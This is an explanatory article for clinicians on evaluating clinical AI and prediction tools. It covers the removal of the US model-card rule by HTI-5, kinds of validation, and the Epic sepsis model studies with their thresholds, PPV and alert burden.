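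In *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) studied a model that looked for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube (a chest drain), and most of the images labelled as pneumothorax showed one. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients without a drain are the ones who need the tool, because doctors have already found the collapsed lung in the others.

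A risk score can also use treatment as an input. For example, the record-system company Epic included antibiotic orders in its sepsis model.

These X-ray models are old, but newer and much larger models still seem to take shortcuts. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested six leading models, including GPT-5, on standard sets of medical questions, many of which came with images. The models often answered correctly even after the researchers removed the image, so they must have relied on other clues, such as the wording of the question. Because the study used exam questions rather than patients, it doesn't show how often hospital products make this mistake, but it does show that a high score on such questions is poor evidence that a model can read an image.

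The California Department of Justice cites another study from 2025, led by Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles, which gave psychiatric cases to large language models. Two models recommended medication for a patient with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder when the case did not mention race, but not when it did. The researchers attributed this to bias in the models' training text.

The companies have since released newer models, which may do better. A clinician can try the same checks on any tool that accepts invented cases by removing the image, or changing a detail that shouldn't matter, and seeing whether the answer changes. For an image tool, a clinician can also ask the vendor for results in untreated patients alone and for each hospital separately. A vendor who has only the combined figure cannot rule out the kind of shortcut that Zech or Oakden-Rayner found.

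### Where to look for the answers

Clinicians can start with the vendor's user manual or technical description, which usually states the tool's intended use and sometimes its training data. Hospitals often get little more than this. In California's inquiry, many hospitals relied on the vendor's own assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and had little insight into how the vendor had built it. They said important details were often proprietary.

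If the FDA has authorised the tool as a medical device, the agency's public database usually contains a summary of the evidence, searchable by product name. These summaries are good for finding the exact intended use and the type of testing, but they often lack details about the patients. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) examined the documents for 692 devices. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied, and 81.6% did not report their age.

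Published papers often describe the training data in detail, including a table of patients' characteristics. But a paper may describe an earlier version of the tool, so the clinician should compare version numbers and dates before relying on the paper.

A model card is a short, standard description of a model's purpose, data, testing and limits. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, offers a voluntary one that is often compared to a food nutrition label. According to a letter from the California Department of Justice, 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, adopted CHAI's card in 2025. A shared format makes it easier to compare products and notice missing information. But developers supply the information, and they sometimes exaggerate. The letter mentions a company that settled with the Texas attorney general in 2024 over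 claims about its products.

### The rule that required model cards

For about two years, American regulation has required something similar to a model card for many tools. The regulator, the federal office for health information technology (ONC, until recently called ASTP), certifies electronic record systems. Certification is voluntary, but health care providers need a certified system to take part in Medicare's programme for sharing records electronically. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

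ONC's rule HTI-1 gave developers of certified systems until 31 December 2024 to make facts about their predictive tools available to users. The rule calls these facts source attributes, and Nonalgorithmic counts 31 of them. The rule's definition of a predictive tool covered both simple regression scores and large language models. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Analysis* (2023) lists the main requirements.

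| Subject | What the developer had to describe |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The output, the intended use and uses outside the tool's scope; who developed and funded it |
| Data | The training and test data; any use of demographic, social or health-status data |
| Testing | Accuracy and fairness in the test data, and in outside data where available |
| Upkeep | The schedule for further validation; accuracy and fairness in local data where available |

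The descriptions had to be in plain language, and users had to be able to reach them from the record system. Developers also had to assess and reduce the risks of their tools, and publish how they did so.

The developer of a record system had to supply the facts only for tools it had made itself. If a hospital connected a sepsis tool from another company, the system only had to show which facts were unavailable. A doctor could therefore open a card that complied with the rule and find nothing useful in it. The list that HIMSS gives also has no separate entry for who assigned the outcome label or how the developer handled missing values, although a thorough description of the training data would include both.

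### Why ONC is dropping it

On 29 December 2025, ONC proposed removing these requirements, and it published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. From 28 December 2026, HTI-5 removes all the source-attribute requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

ONC gave several reasons in the proposal (Federal Register, 2025). Developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information while caring for patients. ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at a source attribute since the start of 2025. It had once estimated that the rule would save up to $3 billion over ten years by leading hospitals to choose better sepsis models, but now saw no sign of such benefits. Developers also complained that the rule burdened makers of certified systems but not other technology companies.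 ONC added that removing the rule would encourage innovation and comply with a January 2025 executive order on American leadership in AI.

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), is more broadly about reducing burdens on developers. The health department estimates that the rule will save $1.55 billion, a figure that covers much more than model cards. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC also argued that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination.

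A large majority of those who commented on this part of the proposal opposed it. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would have to vet the tools themselves, as Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) notes. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers had always been the hospital's purchasing, safety and governance teams, who need the information before a tool goes live, rather than doctors on the ward.

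The California Department of Justice argued that if providers found the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them. It cited a March 2025 CHAI survey in which about 90% of over 150 responses rated transparency as important. It also warned that hospitals would find it harder to obey Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination against patients. Regulations under Section 1557 require providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision-support tools use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability.

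Neither side has shown whether the cards changed what hospitals bought or how patients fared. ONC's lack of evidence means little after less than a year, particularly since a hospital that rejects a tool after reading its card has no reason to publish its decision. The CHAI survey isn't strong evidence either, because it asked the coalition's own members for their opinions. The objection about who reads the cards is more convincing. ONC is probably right that clinicians are busy, but a purchasing committee has more time and can reject a tool before any patient is exposed to it.

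Relying on the FDA has limits too, because many tools inside record systems are not legally medical devices. But vendors of these tools still have some reason to disclose their data and validation, because doing so can help them meet the legal test for staying outside the FDA's definition of a device.

### What a hospital can still demand

HTI-5 doesn't forbid model cards or require developers to remove features they have already built. Some developers will probably keep their cards. A hospital can save copies of the existing cards while the requirement lasts, as a record of what each vendor claimed.

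After that, the hospital's main leverage is its contract. The National Law Review advises developers to check their remaining obligations under customer contracts, FDA requirements and discrimination law. Legal 500 recommends that providers review their licence and service agreements, and reports commenters' fears that developers will sell the removed features back as optional extras. ONC expects developers to invest their savings in new technology rather than lower their prices.

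Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every update of the model. The questions above suggest some further terms:

- the exact recorded event used as the outcome label, who or what assigned it, and how often it disagreed with a review of the charts;
- the number of patients, and of patients with the outcome, in each group that the hospital treats;
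- how often each input was missing, and what the tool does when it is missing;
- notice before the vendor retrains the model or changes its inputs;
- permission to test the tool on the hospital's own patients and to share the results with its staff.

A large hospital group can insist on such terms more easily than a small rural hospital can, which is one argument for a national rule. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next proposal, HTI-6, but it is unclear whether that would include new disclosure requirements. Individual clinicians rarely negotiate contracts, but they can ask the committee that approved a tool whether anyone put the questions to the vendor and what the vendor answered.

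## Where, when and on whom the tool was tested

A vendor who calls a tool "validated" may mean any of three kinds of test. All three compare the model's output with known outcomes in patients whose records the developer did not use to fit the model. They differ in where those patients come from.

### Internal, external and local validation

Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same source as the training data. The developer of the invented sepsis score used the 10,000 admissions set aside for this. A good result shows that the model learned more than the quirks of its training records, but not how it would perform in a hospital with different patients, laboratories and billing staff.

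External validation tests the model on patients from another source, such as a fifth hospital. Researchers also count a test on later patients from the original four hospitals, because treatments and equipment may have changed since. A good result shows that the model can work in at least one other place or period.

Local validation tests the tool on patients from the hospital that will use it, so it gives clinicians there the most relevant evidence. The hospital can run the tool silently for a few months, calculating scores that nobody on the wards sees, and analysts later compare the scores with what happened to the patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent run of a newer Epic model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham between March and August 2024. Hiding the scores matters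 because an alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and blood cultures, which some definitions then count as evidence of sepsis.

### Why one good result elsewhere is not enough

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that an external test shows how a model performed in one place, during one period and on one group of patients, so passing it does not make the model valid in general.

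Patients differ between hospitals, even when researchers apply the same entry criteria. One study tested several models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of the patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model ranked patients by risk more accurately at the cancer centres.

A tool's performance also depends on how much patients vary within a hospital. If everyone on a ward is old and frail, a score gives them all similar risks and is less able to rank them correctly. Across 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the data used to develop them to 0.64 in external tests. Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third of the fall to the external patients being more alike. A lower AUROC at a new hospital may therefore mean only that its patients are more alike, but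 the tool is still less useful to the doctors there.

Hospitals also measure things differently. Those that check patients for delirium more than once a day will find more of it than those that check once. Equipment differs too, and a model can come to depend on it. One model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78 in an internal test. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52, close to chance, when they also matched the type of scanner and the urgency of the order. The model's score on the internal test had depended on recognising how the hospital handled patients with suspected fractures. A model fitted to rough measurements may also do worse with precise ones.

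Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its AUROC averaged 0.77, but the researchers estimated that it could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87 in a new group. A doctor who had seen only one of the 24 results would have known little about how well the model would perform locally. Some journals also require an external test before they will accept a paper on a new model, and Van Calster and colleagues worry that this encourages authors to pick one setting where the model happened to do well and report that result.

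Consistent results from dozens of varied hospitals would be much more reassuring, but they still wouldn't guarantee that the tool will work at another hospital, or at the same ones some years later.

### What to look for in a test

Most published tests include a table of patients' characteristics, which a clinician can compare with the patients on their own ward, starting with age, severity of illness and the share who have cancer. The first version of Epic's sepsis model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, as Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

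Clinicians can also check how many of the test patients had an outcome that was ever in doubt. In the test by Dutta and colleagues, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. The model's AUROC was 0.89 over all visits but only 0.75 among patients whom the emergency department admitted, which is the relevant figure for a doctor on a ward.

The frequency of the outcome in the study matters because PPV will be lower on a ward where the outcome is rarer. A surprising frequency can also be a sign that the testers defined the outcome in an unusual way.

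The definition of a condition can change a test's result a great deal. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same model and the same 198,494 visits. The model's AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting (2,366 cases), 0.89 under one common in research (5,832 cases), and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance (3,881 cases). Each figure is correct for its definition, but a doctor learns less from a test if its definition doesn't match the patients the doctor wants to be warned about.

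The test also needs enough patients who had the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller group, which is usually the group with the outcome. If 5% of admissions involve sepsis, a hospital needs 2,000 to 4,000 admissions. A children's emergency department where 0.3% of visits involve sepsis needs about 33,000 to 67,000 visits.

A good study reports results separately for particular groups of patients, but these groups can also include too few cases for the results to be reliable. Dutta and colleagues reported results for 1,397 women admitted through obstetrics, among whom the research and surveillance definitions of sepsis each identified only one case. The AUROC was 0.80 by the research definition and 0.04 by the surveillance definition. Because each figure depends on a single case, a midwife cannot use either to judge how well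 the tool works.

Finally, it helps to know who tested the tool. Testers decide which patients to leave out, how to define the outcome and which scores to count. Each choice can be reasonable and still favour the tool, so a test by people who neither built nor sell it is stronger evidence.

### The first Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Independent researchers have tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model more thoroughly than most hospital software. Epic says its record system serves 54% of US patients, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). The model is a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the invented score, and Epic fitted it to records from three health care organisations. It scores every inpatient from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic recommended setting the alert threshold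 between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of them with sepsis. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis (67%). It caught 33% of sepsis cases, while random alerts at the same rate would have caught about 18%.

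These figures give a PPV of 12%, so staff had to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. Most of the 843 patients whom the model correctly identified were already receiving treatment, and only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. On average, staff had to assess about 38 patients with alerts to find one septic patient whose treatment was late.

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from how each defined sepsis. In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that Epic had used sepsis billing codes, which staff assign differently across hospitals and departments. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A septic patient whom clinicians missed could therefore count as healthy, and a model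 could score well by predicting when doctors would act.

The Michigan researchers counted a patient as septic if the patient met federal surveillance criteria, or had a sepsis billing code together with measured signs of inflammation and organ damage. Singh, who did not accuse Epic of miscalculating, said that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and that Epic's definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

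A later result from another hospital supports him. Dutta and colleagues note that researchers who judged the same first version of the model by diagnosis codes found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic denied that its model was secret and said that hospital administrators could see the full formula, the inputs and the accuracy figures. Customers could therefore see some of the warning signs, such as the use of antibiotic orders as an input. But they could not have learned from the formula that the model would miss two thirds of Michigan Medicine's sepsis cases, which researchers found by comparing its scores with patients' outcomes.

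### Counting only the early predictions

Another problem is that Epic's tool uses antibiotic orders as an input, so its score can rise simply because a doctor already suspects an infection.

A tool can score well without giving doctors any new information. Suppose a tool's only rule is to raise an alert whenever a doctor orders antibiotics. In the invented test data, doctors order them early for 400 of the 500 patients with sepsis and for 950 of the 9,500 without it, so the tool has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and an AUROC of 0.85. If testers count only the alerts raised before the antibiotic order, there are none, and the AUROC falls to 0.5.

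Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, applied this kind of timing test to the Epic model. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each one, they took the patient's highest score before a cut-off point, and they ran the analysis with three cut-offs. The last cut-off was the first sign that clinicians had acted, which could be an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

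| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before clinicians had acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With all scores counted, the model did better at Michigan than Epic had claimed. This suggests that Michigan's patients were not unusually hard to rank, and that most of the difference in results came from which scores were counted. With only the early scores counted, the model was no better than chance. Its PPV was 5%, about the share of all patients who had sepsis, so a patient with an early alert was no more likely to have sepsis than any other patient.

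In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had acted before the patient met the sepsis criteria. When they ordered antibiotics or tests, the median order came between 43 and 55 minutes before that point. So although the test stopped when a patient met the criteria, the AUROC of 0.62 still includes many scores that the model calculated after somebody had become suspicious.

The fall to 0.47 has other possible explanations. The model has less information early in a stay. Patients typically had 22 orders on record when clinicians first acted, compared with 79 when the patients met the criteria. Taking each patient's highest score probably also lowers the figure, because a patient without sepsis may have days in hospital in which to reach a high score, while observation of a septic patient may end after a few hours.

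To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. They suspect that the extra drop came from inputs that reflect clinicians' judgement, particularly antibiotics. The comparison supports this but doesn't prove it, since they did not remove antibiotics from Epic's model and test it again.

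An order is also an imperfect sign of suspicion. Some doctors order a lactate test routinely, and a well-timed alert could still persuade a hesitant doctor to start treatment after ordering a test. Even so, a clinician can ask any vendor of a warning tool how well it performed before staff began to act. The vendor needs only the times of the scores and orders, which every electronic record contains. A tool can also do well on this check. When Dutta and colleagues repeated it on the second version of Epic's model, performance hardly changed, except that AUROC fell to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate order.

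### Other hospitals and other tools

When the first version was tested in Houston, its alerts also came late. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The alerts caught 14.7% of the sepsis cases that developed within six hours, and 7.6% of the alerts were correct. Among patients with both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun. Most of the patients were Hispanic or Black, and the researchers believe these patients differed from those in Epic's data. But they also used a different definition of sepsis, so the study cannot show how much of the poor result was due to the patients.

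HealthITAnalytics describes a 2023 study in which the model outperformed three older scores that doctors can calculate by hand, though this study also found that the model's alerts came too late to be much help.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first version have produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Someone could accurately cite either figure as the result of an external validation.

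Epic's other tools have also generally performed worse than the company's figures indicated, though by smaller amounts. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined 22 studies covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* gives the average results.

| Epic tool | Average AUROC | Below the range Epic reported? |
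|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index (transfer to intensive care, or death on the ward) | 0.79 | No |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 0.76 | Yes |
| Unplanned Readmission Model | 0.70 | Yes |
| Sepsis Model | 0.65 | Yes |
| Risk of Patient No-Show | 0.62 | No |

The Deterioration Index held up best. The no-show model also stayed within Epic's range, but its AUROC of 0.62 is still weak. These averages combine studies with very different patients and methods, so they don't predict how a model will perform at any one hospital. The sepsis average has no clear meaning because the tests behind it counted different scores and used different definitions.

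Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. Hospitals can fit its current sepsis model to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for this model at four health systems, with large differences between sites. Epic agrees with the reviewers about local testing, and tells customers in *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* that predictive models "require analysis and tuning" to work properly in their setting.

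Some tools perform well outside the health system that built them. Duke University's health system built Sepsis Watch for its own emergency department, and its developers wrote in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that they had not yet shown how it would perform elsewhere. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) then tested it on 205,005 emergency visits at four sites of Summa Health, a community health system, and reported the results in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at all four sites, which is high and unusually consistent.

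The result is encouraging, but it comes from people with a stake in the tool. Most of the paper's authors worked at Duke's innovation institute or at a company called Cohere Med, according to an earlier version, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*. Emergency departments also see many patients who obviously don't have sepsis, which makes it easier to rank patients by risk. Another measure, roughly the average PPV across alert thresholds, was only 0.18 to 0.25, so a hospital should still expect many false alarms. A hospital considering Sepsis Watch could reasonably ask for a timing test and separate results for admitted patients.

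A sepsis alert for children had a more mixed result. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes an independent test at two emergency departments in one children's health system. Sepsis was rare, with 741 cases in 268,102 visits before the alert went live and 1,114 in 331,061 afterwards. Once the researchers took account of the threshold and the timing of alerts in practice, the model predicted sepsis less well than the vendor had reported. They attributed the gap to differences in local routines, record-keeping and patients.

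Septic children received their first intravenous fluids about 17 minutes sooner after the hospitals introduced the alert, which told staff to gather and discuss the child. They received antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to 4%, which could have been due to chance. The tool did not prove to be a reliable predictor, but the alert and the meeting it triggered may still have helped. Because the researchers compared the periods before and after the alert began, other changes at the hospitals could also explain some of the improvement.

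## What an alert means at a particular hospital

A clinician can estimate what share of a tool's alerts are correct from how common the condition is among local patients and the tool's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the hospital uses. Tests of the second version of Epic's sepsis model, done the same way at four health systems, show how much this share can differ between hospitals.

Epic released this version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees. Like the first version, it scores each patient from 0 to 100, and it updates the score every 15 minutes. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using it and that more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

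*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. An encounter is one emergency department visit or hospital stay. The researchers used the definition of sepsis common in research and ignored scores produced after a patient met it. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases there.

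### Alerts per 1,000 encounters

At Michigan, 4.1% of encounters involved sepsis, or 41 in every 1,000. With a sensitivity of 0.60, the model raises an alert for 25 of these patients and misses 16. With a specificity of 0.83, it also raises an alert for 17% of the 959 patients without sepsis, or 163. Of the 188 patients with an alert, 25 have sepsis, so the PPV is 13%.

At MetroHealth, 18 in 1,000 encounters involved sepsis. The model catches 11 of these and misses 7. Its specificity was 0.96, so it raises false alerts in 4% of the other 982 encounters, or 39. These counts give a PPV of about 22%, while the study reports 20%. Rounding in the published figures probably explains the difference.

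| Per 1,000 encounters | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 41 | 64 | 35 | 18 |
| True alerts | 25 | 38 | 21 | 11 |
| False alerts | 163 | 112 | 58 | 39 |
| Missed cases | 16 | 26 | 14 | 7 |
| Reported PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, where its AUROC was 0.92. But a larger share of its alerts were correct at OHSU, where its AUROC was 0.85, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. If MetroHealth had OHSU's rate of sepsis and the model kept its sensitivity and specificity, about half of its alerts there would be correct. In practice, specificity would probably be lower among sicker patients like OHSU's.

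The absence of an alert is less reassuring than it may seem. At Michigan, 98% of patients without an alert were free of sepsis, but so were 96% of all patients.

The study also excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if the blood count isn't available. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those are counted as cases where the tool gave no usable warning, the tool caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases instead of 60%.

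A hospital without its own results can use the sensitivity and specificity from the published sites, but the estimate will be rough. If 2% of its encounters involve sepsis, Michigan's figures imply 12 true alerts and 167 false ones per 1,000 encounters, a PPV of 7%. MetroHealth's figures imply 12 true and 39 false, a PPV of 23%. The hospital can narrow this range by considering which site it resembles. The model did worse at Michigan and OHSU, large referral centres where more of the sepsis developed after patients had left the emergency department.

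### How the second version compares with the first

The second version outperformed the first at every site and threshold. When the researchers set both models to catch 60% of cases, the second version's PPV ranged from 13% to 26% and the first's from 7% to 14%. When they counted only scores from before clinicians had acted, the second version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, and its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order, depending on the site.

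The comparison may slightly overstate how well the second version performs. All four health systems had refitted it to their own patients, so the study can't show how well it works without refitting. It was also the version that raised alerts during the study, and those alerts may have prompted orders that then counted as evidence of sepsis. However, recorded sepsis did not become more common at the hospitals after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

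### Choosing the threshold

A hospital can't safely copy another hospital's threshold or a vendor's suggested starting value. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Epic recommended 25 for initial testing, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from Tufts Medicine.

One threshold can also work very differently for different patients in the same hospitals. At Tufts, a threshold of 25 caught 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69 but raised false alerts for 32% of those without sepsis. Among patients under 34, it caught only 35% of cases but raised false alerts for fewer than 1% of those without sepsis. Doctors on a geriatric ward would have good reason to judge this tool differently from doctors who treat young adults.

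Lowering a threshold catches more cases but produces more false alerts, and a hospital can calculate how many. Dutta and colleagues found that the second Epic model caught 82% of cases at Mass General Brigham with a threshold of 9, where its PPV was 11%. With a higher threshold that caught 60%, its PPV was 20%. In 10,000 encounters, of which 294 involved sepsis, the lower threshold would catch 242 cases and produce about 1,880 false alerts. The higher one would catch 176 cases and produce about 710. The lower threshold therefore produces about 18 more false alerts for each additional case it catches. Whether that is acceptable depends on what staff do after an alert. Eighteen quick looks at patients would be a much smaller burden than 18 unnecessary courses of antibiotics.

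Dutta and colleagues chose the threshold of 9 using a statistical rule that balances sensitivity against specificity. The rule doesn't account for the harm from a missed case or the time wasted on a false alert. For patients admitted through the emergency department, it gave a threshold of 18, which 36% of these patients reached. Few wards could give urgent attention to more than a third of their new patients. PPV also depended on the definition of sepsis. It was 11% under the research definition, 7% under the definition for quality reporting and 6% under the definition for public health surveillance.

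Some hospitals may want two thresholds. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes a score that predicts when a patient's condition will worsen. Its lower threshold caught 52% of cases with a PPV of 9%, and its higher one caught 39% with a PPV of 14%. A ward could have a nurse check patients who pass the lower threshold and call a doctor only for those who pass the higher one.

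*From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that clinicians agree on an alert budget, the number of alerts staff can handle, before anyone trains the model. In its example, software scores 20 intensive-care patients six times a day, producing 120 scores. If 5% of the scores trigger an alert, staff receive six alerts a day, and with a PPV of 20%, about five of them are of no use. If the unit will tolerate only two alerts a day and wants at least one in three to be useful, no more than 1.7% of scores can trigger an alert, and PPV must be at least 33%.

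None of the four health systems reached a PPV of 33% at the threshold that caught 60% of cases. A unit that required 33% would have to raise the threshold and miss more cases, or do without the tool. Dutta and colleagues found that PPV never exceeded 50%, even at thresholds that few patients reached.

Limiting false alerts doesn't by itself guarantee that many alerts will be correct. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an older emergency-department model whose developers aimed to catch 80% of septic patients with no more than 15 false alerts a day. It caught 76%, and its false-positive rate of 4.7% works out to about 10 false alerts a day. But if sepsis was as rare as in the records used to build the model (about 4 cases in 1,000 visits), fewer than one alert a day was correct.

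### Counting stays or counting predictions

The PPVs in the table for the four health systems count each encounter once. An alert counts as correct if the score passed the threshold at any time before the patient developed sepsis. If a patient's score first passes the threshold on Monday morning and sepsis begins on Wednesday night, the encounter counts as one true alert. A doctor who examined the patient on Monday and found nothing wrong would probably remember it as a false alarm.

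Researchers can instead judge each 15-minute score above the threshold separately, by checking whether sepsis began within a set period called the time horizon. With a four-hour horizon, all of this patient's high scores on Monday are false positives. PPV is much lower by this method because a high score no longer counts as correct if sepsis begins later in the stay, after the horizon has passed.

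| Sepsis begins within | Michigan: PPV | Michigan: evaluations per case | MetroHealth: PPV | MetroHealth: evaluations per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2% | 69 | 2% | 43 |
| 12 hours | 3% | 35 | 5% | 21 |
| The rest of the stay | 13% | 8 | 24% | 4 |

At Michigan, staff who responded to every high score would have to make 69 evaluations for each one that was followed by sepsis within four hours. No hospital would ask for this, since many of those scores come from the same patient, 15 minutes apart. Still, the figure is a reason not to treat a high score as a sign that sepsis is about to begin.

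The count a clinician needs depends on what the hospital expects staff to do after an alert. If an alert only adds the patient to a list for closer observation, the count per stay is reasonable, because the patient can remain on the list for days. If staff have to draw blood cultures and consider antibiotics at once, the count per prediction with a short horizon is closer to their experience.

The Tufts preprint scored the model both per stay and per prediction on 31,951 hospitalisations. Its AUROC was 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction. Its PPV was 14.5% per stay, or 6 false alerts for every true one, and 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

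To count results per stay, the Tufts researchers used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score from the whole stay for patients who didn't. This left out false alarms earlier in a septic patient's stay. Septic patients typically stayed for almost a week, but half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alert. The researchers point out that no clinician could choose scores this way, because they would have to know who will develop sepsis and when.

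For the count per prediction, the study made a check every hour from the second hour onwards. Each check took the highest score from the previous two hours and recorded whether sepsis began in the next eight. This is closer to what a clinician faces, but the choice of two and eight hours also affects the result.

Other hospitals found a smaller gap. At Michigan, AUROC was 0.82 per stay and 0.75 per prediction with a four-hour horizon, and at Mass General Brigham it was 0.89 per stay and 0.84 per prediction with an eight-hour horizon. Tufts used the general version of the model without refitting it to local patients, which may partly explain its worse result. The preprint has also not been peer reviewed. Still, AUROC was higher per stay than per prediction in all three studies, so a clinician who hears a single AUROC for a tool that recalculates its score all day should ask which method produced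 it.

### Alert burden

Alert burden, the number of alerts that staff receive in a given time, can't be calculated from PPV alone. Michigan and MetroHealth each had about 270 encounters a day during the study. With the thresholds in the table, the model would flag about 50 patients a day at Michigan, 7 of them with sepsis, and about 13 a day at MetroHealth, 3 of them with sepsis. Staff at Michigan would have almost four times as many patients to check, not counting repeat alerts.

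Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, measured the burden of a different tool in alerts per patient per day. Their model predicts emergencies such as cardiac arrest and unplanned intubation in a children's intensive care unit of about 100 beds. They tested it on old records, where it made a prediction every hour and paused for 12 hours after each alert. When it warned of 80% of the emergencies, it produced 0.20 alerts per patient per day, or about 10 per 12-hour shift across the unit.

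If each admission is counted once, staff would have to check about 9 children for each one who had an emergency. But the model produced roughly 30 alerts for each emergency it caught, because many children had alerts on several days. The difference between the two counts was larger for the unit's existing rule-based tool. When Mehta and colleagues set the new model to catch the same share of emergencies as the old tool, the old tool's burden was 1.6 times the model's per admission, but it produced more than three times as many alerts per day.

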